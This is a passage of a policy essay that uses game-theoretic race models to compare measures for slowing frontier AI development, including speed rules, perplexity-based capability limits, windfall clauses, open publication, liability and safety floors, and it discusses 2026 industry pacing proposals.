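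Cheating on the looser rule is harder to hide and gains a developer less. To finish six months early, a developer would have to raise its research share from 7.7 to about 19 percent. Its expected payoff would rise by only about 6 percent, because each month saved at that pace adds much more danger. So developers would be most tempted to break the rule that reduces risk the most.

These calculations assume that rivals never find out about cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can respond to each other, so the threat of a renewed race can sustain a slower pace without any law if cheating is detected soon enough.

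### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask for a pause. The Decoder compares the request to asking for brakes and adds that the signatories disagree among themselves. The signatories include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the statement.

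According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Their concern, like Anthropic's complaint about its rivals earlier in the year, is about speed rather than the cost of safety.

Some of the people who wrote the testing and reporting laws seem to agree. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree on a pacing framework, describing coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their own laws are mild, so they may still think a strict safety floor would do more.

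That month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gan cites it for an objection from inside the industry: a developer that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. At about the same time, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). After announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a post in which its policy staff asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

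The most specific plan came in November, when Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

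In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is harsh but has some basis. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge of this kind would fail because each developer would gain by breaking it.

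### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use an equivalent figure, loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit based on perplexity would account for the ways developers keep finding to train better models with the same number of chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who makes this point.

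The main weakness is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, when he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

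A limit on perplexity alone can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the usual pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, those 22 points would be about a year and a half of progress, all of which the limit would have allowed.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast) as those of the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers that couldn't improve the first stage of training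 would put more effort into the second.

In Gan's model, even halving the speed of three developers, so that each takes 37 months instead of 18, would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent. But this comparison leaves out the danger that a perplexity limit would encourage developers to use reinforcement learning despite the alignment problems it brings.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could cheat simply by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear less capable than it was. They still think the proposal would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing, and they think perplexity is harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe. Pachocki himself had listed four difficulties, including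 that developers' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

It also matters whose progress on safety would raise the limit. Suppose one developer reaches a limit in month 10 and another in month 13. If the limit rises for both in month 16, they start the next stage together, and the leader has gained only three months of better sales. But if each may continue once its own monitoring is good enough, the first to qualify goes on alone. Pachocki wrote of "our ability" to monitor AI, which could mean developers' shared ability or each developer's own. Kaplan reads it the second way.

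Kaplan's version would give developers a competitive reason to do safety research, just as a pass mark for releases can. The version with a shared date would do more to shrink the leader's advantage. Neither would stop developers from using the wait to find better training methods, a risk that Lorica says Anthropic raised. Whoever found the best methods could pull ahead as soon as the limit rose.

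### Who would gain from a slower race

Critics often accuse AI executives of asking for restrictions to protect their own market position. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects this accusation when discussing an earlier Amodei essay, mainly because Amodei seems sincere. This reply is weak because a rule can protect established companies whatever its supporters intend.

How much protection they get depends on the rule. To match the leader's research, a newcomer with a quarter of the leader's chips has to devote four times as large a share of its chips to research. An equal limit on research shares would forbid that and keep the newcomer behind. A limit on capability helps the newcomer, because the leader has to wait at the limit while others catch up. The accusation is therefore much stronger against Gan's rule than against OpenAI's proposal.

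With research limited to 7.7 percent of computing power and safety at 5 percent, established companies would also have 87 percent left for serving customers, up from 45 percent in the race. Customers would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. An agreement among rivals to limit research this way might break competition law. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish an agreement on research pace or safety from one on prices or output, but doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless.

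The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Axios reports that American developers and officials fear China would take the lead if only the US slowed down. In October, the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, so a 12-month delay that bound only American companies could erase that lead. Judging by Gan's figures for a single restrained developer, the delay could also lose much of its safety benefit, although the paper doesn't model foreign competition.

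Supporters reply that they want an international agreement, and that the July statement calls only for the ability to slow down. This answers the charge that they want America to stop alone, but it leaves open whether China would agree and whether either country could detect cheating in time.

### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause shrinks the prize by having developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, and Bova and colleagues add it to the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

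The effect depends on how much developers value the causes that receive the money. Bova and colleagues call their measure donation enmity. At 0, a developer is as happy with the donation as with keeping the money, and at 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. If the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize and donation enmity is *d*, two things change:

1. Winning safely is worth 1 − *τd* instead of 1, because the winner values the donated money less than money it keeps.
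2. Losing to a safe rival is less painful, because the loser also values the donation. Enmity *e*, which measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, shrinks to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

The developers then behave as they would in a race with this lower enmity. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.2 ahead in a winner-take-all race (*e* = 1). Suppose donation enmity is also 0.2.

| Share of the prize given away | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
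|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 64% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 83% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by giving away 83 percent of the prize, because it then no longer has an 80 percent chance of losing everything. Giving away more reduces its share without making its AI any safer.

Small pledges have little effect on safety. A safety floor of 0.4 would by itself raise the leader's safety level to 0.6, and only a pledge of more than 71 percent of the prize would improve on that.

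Developers might find it easier to sign before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, there are two developers, the maximum capability is 2, and a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is 23 percent and each developer expects a payoff of 0.58. If they pledged the whole prize, the risk would fall to zero and each would expect 1 − *d*, where *d* is donation enmity, so both would sign if *d* was no more than 0.42.

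More competition makes the clause more attractive. With five developers, the risk without the clause is 45 percent and the expected payoff is only 0.33, so all five would sign at a donation enmity of up to 0.67, even if they thought the donation worse than a rival's victory.

A developer could still hope to keep its own winnings while the others signed. Bova and colleagues deal with this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. They also find that developers that signed early would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. But the winner might still not pay. By the time it wins, it has already gained whatever safety the clause provided, and it may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

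The model also assumes that developers can divide the prize by sharing money. If developers race because the winner would control the most powerful technology in the world, the winner would keep most of the prize even after donating the profits.

A smaller prize also reduces the risk in Gan's model, but doesn't eliminate it. If the prize falls from three times the worth of each developer's ordinary business to the same worth, the developers cut research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent.

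### Publishing discoveries at once

Open publication keeps the prize the same size but prevents anyone from winning it by doing more research. In Gan's ideal case, where publication is immediate and complete, developers slow to the pace that the best common speed rule would set.

Even a short delay would restore part of the incentive to race. If developers could keep their discoveries private for three months, one of them could get up to three months ahead. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning would rise from 33 to about 38 percent.

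Developers have recently published more about their progress than about their methods. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki says that OpenAI's perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern. Kaplan released Anthropic's figures in return. Neither company disclosed the methods behind its figures, and a rival would need those methods to catch up.

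Publishing everything would also help foreign developers, and criminals who would use the discoveries without safeguards. Limiting publication to domestic developers would reduce these dangers only if nobody leaked the results.

### Paying for the danger

Liability addresses a different problem in the race, the hazard externality. A developer that had to compensate others for the harm it caused would take into account more of the danger it adds.

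Gan doesn't model lawsuits, but the case in which each developer counts its rivals' losses as well as its own is a rough guide to their effect. In that case, research falls to 3.1 percent of computing power and the risk falls to 33 percent.

Liability would make rushing more expensive, but it would leave the prize unchanged, and a developer would still improve its odds of winning by hurrying. It would accept another month's wait only if the wait removed at least 2.75 percent of the hazard, and the prize would account for 2.5 of those 2.75 percentage points.

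Liability looks better when the technology is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, making developers count their rivals' losses lowers it to about 8 percent, while removing the effect of speed on the prize lowers it to about 10 percent. The choice between liability and a smaller prize therefore depends on the risk at full speed, which nobody has measured.

Heavy enough damages could outweigh even a large prize. To be as patient as they are under the best common speed rule, Gan's developers would have to give the danger they add 33 times as much weight as they do in the race. Each would have to expect to pay outsiders about 32 times what it stood to lose itself. That much might be fair, given how many people a catastrophe could harm, but a company that had just lost everything couldn't pay it.

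The developer would therefore have to pay for a catastrophe beforehand, for instance through compulsory insurance priced according to the danger or a deposit like the one Tan proposes. Both require someone to estimate the danger in advance. Ordinary lawsuits work better for harms a company can survive, such as a cyberattack on a few of its customers.

### What each measure changes in a developer's decision

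The next table compares the measures in Gan's model, starting from a race with a 75 percent risk. The third column shows how much another month of waiting must reduce the hazard before a developer will accept the delay.

| Measure | What it changes | Hazard cut needed to wait | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 25 percent safety floor | How dangerous each speed is | 8.3% | 75% | 54% |
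| Prize cut by two-thirds | What the winner gains | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| Counting rivals' losses | How much of the danger a developer counts | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Prize that doesn't depend on speed | Whether hurrying improves the odds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Immediate open publication | The odds and the danger a developer counts | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Best common speed rule | Who chooses the speed | 0.25%, for all together | 0.06% | 6% |
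| Speed rule with at most 12 months' delay | Who chooses the speed | Developers can't choose | 7.7% | 47% |

The table compares ideal versions of some measures with realistic versions of others. A law can require a fixed share of safety work, but no law could make every discovery public immediately. It is therefore more useful to compare the safety floor with the prize cut and the 12-month speed rule, neither of which reduces risk much more than the floor does.

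A speed rule still needs a safety floor. In Gan's model, waiting reduces the danger only because developers learn more about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower race would be more dangerous, since they would spend longer running AI systems they didn't know how to control.

A limit on capability research and a safety floor work much better together. If every developer may spend only 5 percent of its computing power on capability research and spends another 5 percent on safety, the risk is 40 percent. The AI Futures Project proposes the same research limit with a safety floor of 25 percent, which would reduce the risk to about 12 percent by Gan's equations. The developers would finish in 33 months either way.

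Liability needs to be paired with a minimum safety standard wherever the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay, because damages beyond that amount don't change its decision. Open publication needs one too, because although it removes a developer's motive to hurry, it lets everyone who can read the results build the same models, including companies that never meant to take precautions.

A windfall clause could make a floor unnecessary if every developer signed it, pledged most of the prize and expected the others to pay. In the 2013 model, the leader would then choose full safety voluntarily. If the pledge were smaller or one developer didn't sign, a reckless rival could still win by skipping precautions, and a floor would be needed to stop it.
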